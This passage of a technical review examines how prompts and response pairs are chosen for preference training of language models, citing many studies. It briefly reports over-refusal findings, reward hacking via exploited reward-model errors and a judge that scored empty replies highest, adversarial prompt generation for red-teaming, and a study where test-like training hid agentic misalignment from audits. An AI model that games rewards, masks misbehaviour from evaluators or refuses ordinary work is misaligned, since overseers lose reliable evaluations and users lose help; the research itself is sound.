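Training with 40,000 of these problems raised the average score on eight maths benchmarks from 46.7 to 56.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.7 to 68.4 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The comparison models trained for the same number of steps on the original problems. The averages include single attempts at two short competition papers, where scores vary a lot between attempts. Using the average over 32 attempts for those papers reduces the gain from 10.0 to 8.3 points for the smaller model and from 7.7 to 4.3 for the larger one.

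These gains combine the effect of targeting weaknesses with the effect of having 40,000 extra problems. Liang and colleagues separated the two in another experiment by choosing existing problems from a large collection. Problems similar to the model's failures led to better results than random ones, which the model soon solved every time. The quality of the problem writer also matters. When a 14-billion-parameter model ran the whole process for itself, the average rose by only 1.2 points.

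### Skill profiles

A single error doesn't show which skill the policy lacks. If the policy fails a word problem that needs both algebra and reading a timetable, either could be the cause. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) borrows a model called DINA from educational testing. DINA assumes that students solve a problem if they have every skill it needs and fail it otherwise, apart from slips and lucky guesses. If the policy solves the other algebra problems but fails the other timetable problems, DINA identifies timetables as the weakness.

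The KITE method prompts the policy to write new problems about its weak skills. It then samples several answers to each problem and measures how much their meanings differ. KITE keeps problems with moderate disagreement, because those with almost none are probably too easy or ones the policy consistently gets wrong, and those with extreme disagreement may be too hard.

Five rounds of KITE raised Llama 3 8B's average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 43.5% to 45.2%. The score was 44.6% with human data alone and 43.2% when KITE ran without the skill profiles. Across five models, KITE beat human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points. The gains are small, but they suggest that untargeted generated problems can be useless or even harmful.

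The skill profiles also suggest a possible reason. In one example, ordinary generated data improved skills the model already had, such as handling money, but made it worse at some it was weak in, such as algebra and scheduling. A language model assigned the skills to each problem and no expert checked its assignments, so Luo and colleagues treat the profiles as a rough guide.

### Adding constraints until responses differ

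Open-ended requests have no success rate to track. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, the tutor, to compare two of the policy's responses to each prompt. If the tutor finds no difference in quality between them and no real weaknesses in either, it adds one requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the rubric, the checklist a judge uses to score responses during training. The tutor checks each prompt again after every pass through the data.

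This would work well for prompt A. Two versions of "yes" are equally good, so the tutor might add "and explain how you differ from a search engine", which the policy would answer with varying success. The tutor should not change prompt D, because two failed proofs both have obvious weaknesses.

Kim and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 4,000 WildChat prompts and tested it on three benchmarks of instructions with many requirements:

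| Training prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 |
| Fixed | 50.5 |
| All rewritten to be harder | 50.2 |
| Eva, adapted to rubric scores | 51.0 |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor | 52.0 |

Making every prompt harder was no better than leaving them all unchanged, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain. But choosing which prompts to change had only a small effect. On a slightly different average, adding requirements to the prompts the tutor picked gave 43.2, compared with 42.8 for the same number of random prompts. Adding a requirement also beat rewriting the whole prompt by 0.3 points. Kim and colleagues say that rewriting moves a prompt away from the original task.

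### Adversarial prompts for safety

Safety training can also use one model to write requests that might lead the policy to respond harmfully, and then train the policy to respond safely. When Li and colleagues applied ReverseGen to safety, the policy's average rate of harmful responses on three test sets fell from 10.9% to 0.8%. It fell to 2.2% when the prompts came from a model that had not learned to seek failures.

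*Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids paying for new labels by reusing human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF. It keeps both responses but rewrites the prompt so that the policy favours the rejected response more. DPO then trains the policy on the rewritten prompts and original responses, and a separate round of DPO trains the rewriting model. The method assumes that the safer response is still better after the prompt changes, which is plausible for safety but would often be false for helpfulness.

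With Mistral 7B, harmful responses fell from 5.9% to 0.4%, compared with 2.1% for ordinary DPO. However, the refusal rate on 250 harmless prompts rose from 20% to 41%, compared with 29% for ordinary DPO. With Llama 3 8B, which already had more safety training, the method did no better than ordinary DPO at reducing harmful responses. A developer who generates harmful requests should probably also generate harmless ones that resemble them, so that the policy learns from the labels to tell the two apart.

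The methods use preference labels in quite different ways:

| Method | Sign of weakness | What trains the policy | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Large reward gap | DPO or reinforcement learning | From a reward model, when the method is DPO |
| ReverseGen | Any failure | Supervised fine-tuning | Only for the proposer, on pairs of prompts |
| SwS | Low and falling accuracy | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | None |
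| KITE | Skills inferred from errors | Supervised fine-tuning | None |
| LLM-as-a-Tutor | Two equally good responses | Reinforcement learning with rubric scores | None, though the tutor compares pairs to decide which prompts to change |
| Adversarial preference learning | Leaning towards the rejected response | DPO | Existing human labels |

Only eva and adversarial preference learning train the policy on preference labels, and neither collects new labels from people. Developers who pay people to judge responses to generated prompts therefore have little direct evidence to guide them.

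### Prompts that exploit reward-model errors

A prompt can have a large reward gap because the reward model scored a response wrongly. Ordinary selection picks such a prompt once, but Eva also writes new versions of it, and the reward model may make the same scoring error on those.

Suppose 5% of the prompts have faulty scores that make their gaps three times as large as those of the others, and that the fault survives rewriting. Even if original prompts make up 20% of every new set, the share of faulty prompts grows to 12% after one round, 24% after two and 40% after three. Some rewrites would remove the fault, so the actual growth would be slower.

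Ye and colleagues keep the reward model fixed. They acknowledge that rewritten prompts may differ from anything in its training data and suggest continuing to train it as the prompts change.

A developer can check for this problem with a few human labels. If two rewards differ by 4, Bradley–Terry predicts that a judge will prefer the higher-scoring response 98% of the time. The developer can pick 100 rewritten prompts with gaps of at least 4 and have people compare the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each. If people agree with the reward model on only 75 of them, the large gaps are partly due to reward model errors, and more rounds of rewriting will probably make the problem worse.

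### Drift from real requests

Repeated rewriting can produce prompts that no user would send. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, a request for C# code for a distributed transaction manager became, by the fourth rewrite, a request for a flowchart of a system for managing microservices, followed by an implementation in Java. Over three rounds of eva, the prompts' average complexity, as rated by a language model, rose from 2.9 to 4.0 out of 5.

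This may be another reason eva helped more on Arena-Hard's technical prompts than on AlpacaEval 2. Rewriting random prompts lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.6 points. Keeping some original prompts in every batch limits the drift, and the exact share doesn't seem to matter much. In the online version, Arena-Hard scores stayed between 61.3 and 62.4 as the share of rewritten prompts varied from 25% to 75%.

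### Unanswerable prompts

Generated prompts can contain contradictions that are easy to miss. In one problem from *SwS*, D is the midpoint of BC, but BD is 3 longer than DC, which is impossible. The reasoning model still gave the answer 15/2. The policy never matched that answer, so the problem was removed by a filter that keeps only problems the policy solves 25% to 75% of the time. A method that looked only for failures would have treated the policy's failure on this problem as a serious weakness.

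In a less obvious example from Kim and colleagues, the original prompt asked for a friendly email reminding an employee that absences of more than two days require a doctor's note. Every response got full marks, so the tutor added a requirement to include the company policy's specific name, which the user had never supplied. A response that inserted the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]" scored 100, and one that told the employee to ask a supervisor scored 60. The scores now differ, but the policy being trained is learning to fill in information that only the user can provide. Language-model judges rated at least 96% of the added requirements as true to the original intent, so they may miss this kind of fault.

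Preference labels don't automatically expose unanswerable prompts, because a judge can always pick one of two responses. The developer can let annotators mark a prompt as unanswerable instead of choosing, then remove its other rewrites before paying for labels on them.

### Improvement only on similar prompts

The policy may improve only on the kind of prompt the developer generates. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K was 24.6% before eva and 24.3% after, although the rewritten prompts included more maths. Both figures are oddly low for this model, so the test may have missed many correct answers. LLM-as-a-Tutor adds requirements to prompts, and its main benchmarks test whether a model can follow many requirements. The gains transferred somewhat to a creative-writing test, where its policy scored 5.38 for following instructions, compared with 5.21 for a policy trained on fixed prompts.

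The risk is greatest when developers write training prompts that resemble the test. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on cases similar to their tests of agentic misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by AI systems that act on their own. The models misbehaved less on those tests, but not on separate automated audits. The training therefore made misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

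Training carried over better when it used very different material, including stories about AIs behaving admirably, conversations in which Claude advises a user on a hard ethical problem, and documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave. Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough, and it worked better to teach the model to explain why some actions are better than others. The effect of a set of examples can also depend on earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had been trained on different documents beforehand.

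These experiments didn't compare ways of choosing prompts for preference labels, but a developer choosing such prompts could easily make the same mistake. If the policy often fails at long legal summaries, the developer might generate 1,000 prompts asking for them and then test the policy on 100 more from the same generator. A better test would also include real legal requests from users, requests to summarize other kinds of documents, and ordinary requests that the policy already handled well.

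## Rare, easy and safety-critical prompts that selection leaves out

Prompts that the policy already handles well belong in the training data as well as the tests, because a policy can lose abilities that its current training doesn't exercise. Most selection rules skip these easy prompts because the responses to them all score about the same. They can also miss rare prompts, which count for little in an average score, and safety-critical prompts, where failures are often too infrequent to appear in a few samples.

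### Rare prompts

Developers usually tune a selection rule by its average score, so they can miss worse answers to rare prompts. Yu and colleagues compared RIP's thresholds on 470 validation prompts. If 1% of such a set, or about five prompts, were medical emergencies, a threshold that ruined the answers to all of them could still score best by slightly improving the rest. The damage would barely show in the final benchmark either. If eight of AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions were emergencies, losing all eight comparisons instead of winning them would lower the win rate by about one percentage point, which is within the noise.

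A rare topic may also need more training than its share of the pool would give it. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to classify images on data in which some classes were much rarer than others, then continued training it with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The more uneven the original data, the longer the network took to learn the rare classes, even when the new training data favoured them. This is a toy experiment, and language models may behave differently.

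### Easy prompts

*Train at Moving Edge* (2026) includes a case study of the maths problems that a selection rule keeps skipping. The easy problems it skipped were often simple computations or routine uses of formulas. Skipping them is a useful way to save compute only as long as the policy can still solve them.

A policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it solves in every sample, but updates on other problems can make it worse at that one. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,275 retests of problems the policy had previously mastered, and 21% of the retests included at least one wrong answer.

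Some of that 21% is due to chance. A policy with a steady 95% success rate on a problem gets all eight samples right 66% of the time, and it then has a 34% chance of making at least one mistake in the next eight. Qin and colleagues provide better evidence of forgetting with a controlled comparison. Starting from the same checkpoint, they returned the same mastered problems to training either at once or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the policy fell behind on them.

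Their method, ReMind, keeps a queue of mastered problems and uses them for about 2% of the training prompts. Problems that the policy gets wrong again return to the queue. These are average scores on eight image-and-text benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| GRPO with 2% random mastered problems | 62.40 |
| GRPO with 2% random problems seen before | 62.92 |
| GRPO with ReMind, 2% of prompts | 64.06 |
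| GRPO with ReMind, 10% of prompts | 62.83 |

Repeating random problems gave 70% of ReMind's gain, so a developer can get much of the benefit without tracking which problems the policy has forgotten. Three more ReMind runs averaged 64.18, so the original run's result was probably not due to luck.

Training on hard examples for too long can also cause forgetting. When Nguyen and colleagues favoured the rare classes, the share of test images that the network got right at least once in several attempts rose at first. It fell with longer training because the network got worse at the common classes.

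Both experiments used rewards for correct answers, so we can only infer that preference training on selected prompts also causes forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because it trains on the model's own current responses. DPO might therefore cause less forgetting when it trains on responses newly sampled from the model than when it trains on old ones.

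Labels on equally good answers are mostly noise, so it makes sense to sample new responses to a few hundred easy prompts after each training round and buy labels only for the prompts whose answers have got worse.

### Failures too infrequent to sample

The policy gives a dangerous answer to prompt E, the question about a friend's overdose, about one time in 100. The chance that n samples include at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

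| Samples | Chance of seeing a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 300 | 95% |

Five samples therefore miss the problem 95% of the time. In general, it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs at rate p.

At the invented price of $0.002 per response, 300 samples for one prompt cost $0.60. Sampling that many for a pool of 10,000 prompts would cost $6,000, six times the price of 1,000 human labels, but for 100 prompts about medical emergencies it would cost only $60. It is cheaper still to look for failures across the whole class. Five samples for each of those 100 prompts give 500 responses for $1. If the policy gives a dangerous response to each prompt 1% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 500 is dangerous. The developer would then know that the class needs labels, though not which other prompts have the same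 problem.

PVar still wouldn't select E if we took more samples. Suppose the safe answers score 2.6 and the dangerous ones −3. Two random responses include one of each only 2% of the time, so E's exact PVar is about 0.005, less than a tenth of the 0.057 for prompt B, the mortgage question. PVar depends on how often the policy fails but doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do. The reward gap works better here, because a single dangerous answer raises it to 5.6, almost as high as prompt C's.

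None of this works if the reward model can't tell a safe answer from a dangerous one. It might give nearly equal scores to two calm, detailed answers to E, even though one advises calling an ambulance and the other letting the friend sleep it off. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models under realistic changes to their inputs and found weaknesses in nearly all of them on two sets of safety questions.

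A separate safety score can reveal the difference. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) combines safety and helpfulness scores, each from 0 to 1, into one reward, so that a clearly unsafe response gets a reward of 0 however helpful it seems. If both answers to E score 0.9 for helpfulness, but one scores 1 for safety and the other 0, multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.9 and 0. The safety scorer can miss the danger too, so a doctor should check some of its judgments on medical prompts.

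### What RIP and eva leave out

To measure RIP's effect on unsafe prompts, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each of their 20,000 WildChat prompts three times and counted a prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 refused at least once on safety grounds. They counted 12.27% of the prompts as unsafe. RIP's final set of 4,538 prompts contained none of these, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about 557.

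The filters on the rejected response caused nearly all of the drop in the unsafe share. Filtering by that response's length alone cut the share to 0.02%, and filtering by its reward alone cut it to 0.04%, while the gap filter left 8.07%. Yu and colleagues explain that the rejected responses to unsafe prompts are typically short and get low rewards. Good refusals are also often short, so a length filter will tend to remove prompts that the policy should refuse.

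Yu and colleagues present this as an advantage and suggest it might make the trained model safer. It might, because a reward model that undervalues refusals could label a harmful answer as the chosen response, and dropping the prompt keeps the policy from learning from that label. But the policy also gets no training on when to refuse. They measured the omission but left safety tests to future work.

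Eva shifts the mix of prompts more gradually. Ye and colleagues show that maths and coding take up a growing share of the prompts over successive rounds. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts concern emergencies, and the reward gaps for those 100 are a twentieth of the average. If 20% of the next round's 10,000 prompts come from the original set, only about 24 of the 10,000 would concern emergencies.

Leaving out these prompts doesn't seem to cause a broad loss of skills, at least at first. One round of eva with DPO changed the scores on six further tests, including truthfulness, maths and general knowledge, by about 0.6 points at most. None of those tests measures whether the policy refuses harmful requests.

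### Safety prompts that rank high at first

Some safety prompts do have a high spread. Guo and colleagues use "How to hack a computer?" as their example of a high-PVar prompt, because a policy might refuse or might give harmful instructions. If it complies with probability q, and the reward model is nearly certain which kind of response is better, then

PVar ≈ q(1 − q) / 2

This gives 0.125 when the policy complies half the time, 0.045 when it complies 10% of the time and 0.005 when it complies 1% of the time. The hacking request ranks above prompt B unless the policy complies less than about 13% of the time. Ranking by PVar therefore selects such prompts when the policy's behaviour is mixed and drops them once refusals are fairly reliable, even though one harmful answer in 100 may be far too many.

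Dropping safety-critical prompts matters more because ordinary training can erase many of a model's refusals, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They taught a model with 1 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then trained it with DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Its refusal rate fell by 11.7, 33.0 and 51.9 points on three sets of harmful requests, an average of 32.2 points. GRPO training only on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers lowered the average refusal rate by 16.9 points.

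The starting refusal rate didn't predict these losses. Another version of the model was trained on text about harmful requests and safety at the end of pretraining. Before DPO or GRPO, it refused no more often than the first version, but it lost only 24.0 points under DPO and 6.1 under GRPO. It also refused harmless requests more often. A developer therefore can't assume that a policy that refuses reliably now will still do so after the next round.

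Lu, Tang and Cavallaro show that refusals can fade when nothing in the training data reinforces them. A rule that removes safety prompts makes such data more likely, but their study didn't select prompts by any rule, so the harm from such a rule is an inference. The size of the safety loss probably also varies between models. *DataShield* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on the same ordinary instructions severely damaged Qwen2.5's safety but had no obvious effect on Llama 3's. Filtering out the riskiest 20% of the examples reduced the damage, so selection can also protect safety if the developer designs it to.

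*SAFER* (2025), which removes suspect pairs from a reward model's training data, provides the closest direct evidence on filtering preference data. Removing a few pairs improved the reward model's safety score, but removing more lowered it again. The paper's explanation is that heavy filtering discards rare borderline cases. That fits the results, though losing any large group of good safety pairs could have the same effect.

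### Adding safety prompts without causing over-refusal

Labeling more safety prompts to make up for those that selection leaves out can teach the policy to refuse too much. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO with a standard way of choosing response pairs raised safety to 100%, but accuracy on a test of over-refusal fell as low as 51.82%. DPO can also reduce over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts in Hausa after supervised fine-tuning. DPO reduced this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt.

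Developers can partly control the result by choosing which responses to pair. For harmful prompts, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pairs a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one. For harmless prompts, it pairs a helpful chosen response with a needless refusal, as does *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026). Prompt E needs both kinds of pair. The chosen response tells the user to call an ambulance and explains what to do until it arrives. One rejected response gives dangerous advice, and another says it can't discuss drugs.

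Direct evidence supports using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning on about 22,000 harmless general instructions with fine-tuning on 248 harmless examples built around the features of harmful requests that trigger refusals. The 248 examples led to less over-refusal. If this carries over to preference training, a developer could address over-refusal with a few hundred labels.

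Existing safety labels need checking before use. When Kumar and colleagues filtered their safety data, GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in SafeRLHF as unsafe. Annotators had picked the safer of two responses, and often both were harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, and some were refusals that annotators had passed over for a more compliant answer. Only 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Annotators labelling new safety prompts should therefore be able to mark both responses as unsafe.

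### Quotas and random prompts

The simplest protection is to reserve some labels before applying the selection rule. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, calls it crucial to split safety data into prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer, so that developers can balance the two separately. Safety prompts may also need different cut-offs. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), most DPO pairs needed a highest score above 6 and a score gap of at least 2. Safety pairs had their own judging instructions and needed only a highest score above 3 and a gap of at least 1.

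A budget of 1,000 labels might look like this:

| Labels | Prompts |
|---|---|
| 700 | Highest-ranked by the selection rule |
| 150 | Random draws from the rest of the pool |
| 50 | Easy prompts whose new answers have got worse |
| 50 | Harmful requests and emergencies |
| 50 | Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones |

The exact numbers are a matter of judgment. The random draws include prompts from large classes that the rule would leave out, such as easy prompts, and give the developer a sample for checking the rule. They add few prompts from small classes. If 100 of the 10,000 prompts in a pool concern emergencies, 150 random draws will include an average of 1.5 emergency prompts, with a 22% chance of including none.

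### Weighting by inverse selection probability

Another approach is to give more weight to prompts that the selection rule was unlikely to pick. Let s(x) be the chance that prompt x gets a label, ℓ(x) its training loss and N the size of the pool. The weighted loss is

(1/N) · sum over the labelled prompts of ℓ(x) / s(x)

A prompt with a 2% chance of selection gets a weight of 50 when it is picked, so on average it counts once. Averaged over repeated selections, the weighted loss therefore equals the mean loss over the whole pool.

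This fails for any prompt with s(x) = 0. The developer never labels it, so its loss is missing from the sum, and nothing in the result shows the gap. A rule that keeps only the top half by PVar gives every prompt in the bottom half a zero chance of being labeled. Adding random draws fixes this, but the weights can then undo the selection. Suppose a developer labels the 800 highest-ranked of 10,000 prompts and 200 random ones from the remaining 9,200. Each top-ranked prompt gets a weight of 1 and each random one a weight of 46, so the random prompts carry 92% of the total weight. Training on this loss would be close to training on 200 random prompts.

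The weights are therefore more useful for estimating how well the policy does on the whole pool than for training the policy. They also only restore each type of prompt to its share of the pool. If prompts about emergencies made up 1% of the pool, they would count for 1% of the loss, however much harm a bad answer could do.

### Worst-group objectives

A developer who cares most about the weakest class can minimise the highest average loss in any group instead of the overall average:

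minimise the maximum over groups g of L(g)

Training can start with equal weights for all groups. Each update multiplies each group's weight by exp(η · L(g)), then rescales the weights to add up to one. The constant η controls how quickly the weights change. Suppose the losses are 0.40 for writing, 0.50 for code and 0.70 for emergencies, and η is 1. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, emergencies would have 84% of the weight, code 11% and writing 4%. In real training, the loss on emergencies should fall as their weight grows, and the weights would then even out.

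A high loss can also mean that people disagree. If annotators split 60 to 40 on questions of taste and 95 to 5 on emergencies, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.67 on the first group and 0.20 on the second. The questions of taste would keep most of the weight even after the model had learned everything it could about them. Subtracting an estimate of each group's minimum loss, based on prompts that several people have labelled, reduces this problem. The method also needs labels from every group, so a small group still needs a quota.

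### Test results for each class

A reward model can have a fairly good average score and still fail on almost every prompt of one kind. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports results for six small reward models on safety tests. The harmlessness models averaged about 70%, but got only 3% to 8% right on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because they almost always scored a refusal above the helpful answer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives six domain scores equal weight in its average, so safety counts for more than its share of ordinary traffic. Even so, a 30-point fall in safety would lower the overall score by only five points.

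A safety evaluation needs at least two measures. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it produces unsafe content in response to harmful ones. A model that refuses everything never produces unsafe content, but it also refuses every harmless prompt.

A developer could report these two rates alongside the results for easy prompts and for each rare topic that matters. Safety tests must be large enough to detect infrequent failures. If 50 responses about emergencies contain no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 responses without a failure, preferably each to a different prompt.

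## Prompt choice against random choice and response choice

Quotas and extra safety tests repair damage that a prompt-selection rule can cause, so a developer needs a good reason to use one. The rule might work better than picking prompts at random. A stronger claim is that choosing prompts matters more than choosing which responses to compare. The two claims need separate evidence, because a rule could beat random choice and still help less than a better choice of responses.

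### Active and random choice in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026) is the most direct test against random choice. Oh and colleagues compared random selection with a version of Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule, using the same number of labels for each. The rule first picks the prompts with the highest response entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

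They trained four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on prompts from UltraFeedback and from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF. The judges were three GPT-5 models and three reward models: Skywork, the weaker DeBERTa, and Beaver-7B, which served as a safety judge. In each setting, one judge labelled the pairs and also decided how often the trained policy beat its starting version. The results cover 27 combinations of policy, judge and dataset, with three runs of each method:

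| Judge | Random choice had the higher win rate | Active choice had the higher win rate | Average lead of active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models | 6 | 0 | −7.6 points |
| Skywork | 4 | 5 | +0.5 points |
| DeBERTa | 7 | 2 | −4.5 points |
| Beaver-7B | 0 | 3 | +7.5 points |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active choice has no consistent advantage, but with the GPT-5 judges, random choice was ahead in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. With two of those judges, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained by active choice won only 49% of comparisons with its starting version, so the labels did not improve it. The policy trained by random choice won 53% and 55%.

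Active choice also took about 20 times as long as random choice. One cycle of selecting pairs and training on them took 181 seconds instead of 9. Whether this matters depends on the price of labels. If a GPU hour cost $4, the extra 172 seconds would cost 19 cents. To recover that, active choice would have to save one label per cycle if human labels cost $1 each, or 19 if AI labels cost one cent each.

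Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already so informative that a random sample is good enough. They didn't test this explanation. The rule could also be at fault, because it favours pairs that the policy already ranks confidently.

### Runs that lost general ability

Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on standard benchmarks and found an exception in favour of active choice. When they trained Gemma-2B on the harmlessness prompts, random choice lowered its average accuracy by 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. Active choice changed it by less than half a point with either judge.

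A few runs did far worse than these averages suggest. For Gemma with Beaver, the three random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which is consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two barely changing. In one example of such a collapse, Gemma's average response length on 16 prompts fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%. Beaver had come to score empty responses above actual answers, so the win rate was useless as a measure of quality.

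The exception looks weaker in the full results. The averages and standard deviations suggest about six collapses in 81 random runs and three in 81 active runs. All three active collapses happened on UltraFeedback, including one in a setting where random choice was stable. If both methods were equally likely to collapse, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. Active choice may make fragile models less likely to collapse during training, but three runs per setting are too few to establish this.

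### How far the negative result extends

The study tested only one active method, on policies of at most 7 billion parameters, and no people judged the responses. It also changed how it chose prompts and how it chose response pairs at the same time, so a harmful pair rule could have cancelled out the benefit of a useful prompt rule.

A different active method has done better. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, look for prompts where the value of the best response is uncertain. For each sampled response, they estimate an upper and a lower bound on its chance of beating a response from the starting model. The prompt's score is

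highest upper bound − highest lower bound

If one response has a chance between 40% and 90% and another has a chance between 60% and 70%, the score is 90 − 60 = 30 points. The method picks the prompts with the highest scores and, for each one, compares the response with the highest upper bound to a random response.

On GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3 8B, this method generally beat random choice, especially late in training. Mehta and colleagues describe the results as somewhat noisy, because they could do only a few runs. They also changed prompts and responses together, so their success, like the failure in Oh and colleagues' study, can't be attributed to prompt choice.

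### Gains from choosing responses

Several studies keep the prompts fixed and change only the responses, which gives a cleaner measure of what response choice is worth. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, collected five responses to each prompt and used a Skywork reward model to rank them from best to worst. They then trained Tulu 3 8B on different pairings. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs:

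| Quality of the response that varies | Chosen response varies, rejected is always the worst | Rejected response varies, chosen is always the best |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | – | 36.5 |
| Low | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 34.2 |
| High | 30.9 | 33.6 |
| Best | 36.5 | – |

Improving the chosen response added 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one made a difference of at most 2.9. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses, without any rejected responses, reached 35.8.

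Pan and colleagues also tested the size of the reward gap separately from the quality of the chosen response. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. In another comparison, they attribute a gain of 3.0 to 4.6 points to a wider gap and describe the quality of the chosen responses as constant, but those responses were better in the wide-gap sets.

Their theory offers an explanation. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

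π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

If β = 1 and a bad response makes up 1% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones, the formula multiplies its weight by 0.1. If it makes up 20% of the rejected ones, the formula multiplies its weight by 0.05. The response becomes unlikely either way, so the exact mix of rejected responses matters little. The derivation assumes that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, which isn't true of real labelling, so the argument is better as an intuition than as a proof.

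Many of the best responses came from other models, so part of the 10.7 points may come from imitating models that write better than the policy. A developer who samples only from the policy can't do this.

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao and colleagues sampled only from the policy. They took 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in the distribution of rewards: the minimum, the maximum, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. For each of four starting models, they trained a policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate was 48.2% when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was two below. It fell to 34.6% when the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the mean. The prompts were the same, so the 13.6-point difference came from the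 choice of responses alone.

For everyday use, they advise choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five will on average be only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 will be about 2.7 below. This may also explain why rejecting the worst response worked best in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which had only five responses per prompt.

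*ActiveUltraFeedback* (March 2026) tests response choice when labels are scarce. Melikidze and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts the same and varied only the rule for picking two responses from those of 30 models. The two rules they propose favor pairs that differ greatly in quality. DRTS draws one plausible set of rewards from the reward model's uncertainty estimates and takes the highest-scoring response, then draws another set and takes the lowest-scoring one. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic difference, which is the upper bound on one response's reward minus the lower bound on the other's.

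The table gives gains in percentage points over the starting model. The middle column averages AlpacaEval 2 and tests of maths, truthfulness and instruction following. The last column is for a reward model trained on the same pairs.

| Rule for picking the pair | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of four benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.7 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2.0 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
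| Two responses that are each likely to be the best | 3.7 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Small and large Qwen models | 31.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 25.9 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 28.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random pairs by about 18 and 20 points on AlpacaEval 2. With 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs, they also did better on average than random choice with 60,000. But the 30 models that wrote the responses differ widely in ability, so the rule for choosing pairs partly determines which models the policy learns from. The gains would probably be smaller if one policy wrote every response.

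Picking two strong responses did worse than random choice. This result can be reconciled with Pan and colleagues' findings if a useful pair needs a good chosen response and a clear difference between the responses, but widening that difference further adds little. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO learns little when the chosen and rejected responses are nearly alike. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) doesn't fit this account, since it found that pairs with smaller predicted differences were better to label. Its labels, like those in the other studies, came from an artificial judge.

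### Why the gains can't be subtracted

Judging by the reported gains, response choice looks stronger than prompt choice. Its gains range from about 3 to 20 points, while selecting prompts by PVar added a point or two, RIP added 9.4 on AlpacaEval 2, and using the reward gap to choose which prompts to rewrite added 2.6 to eva's Arena-Hard score. However, the differences between these figures don't measure how much more response choice helps.

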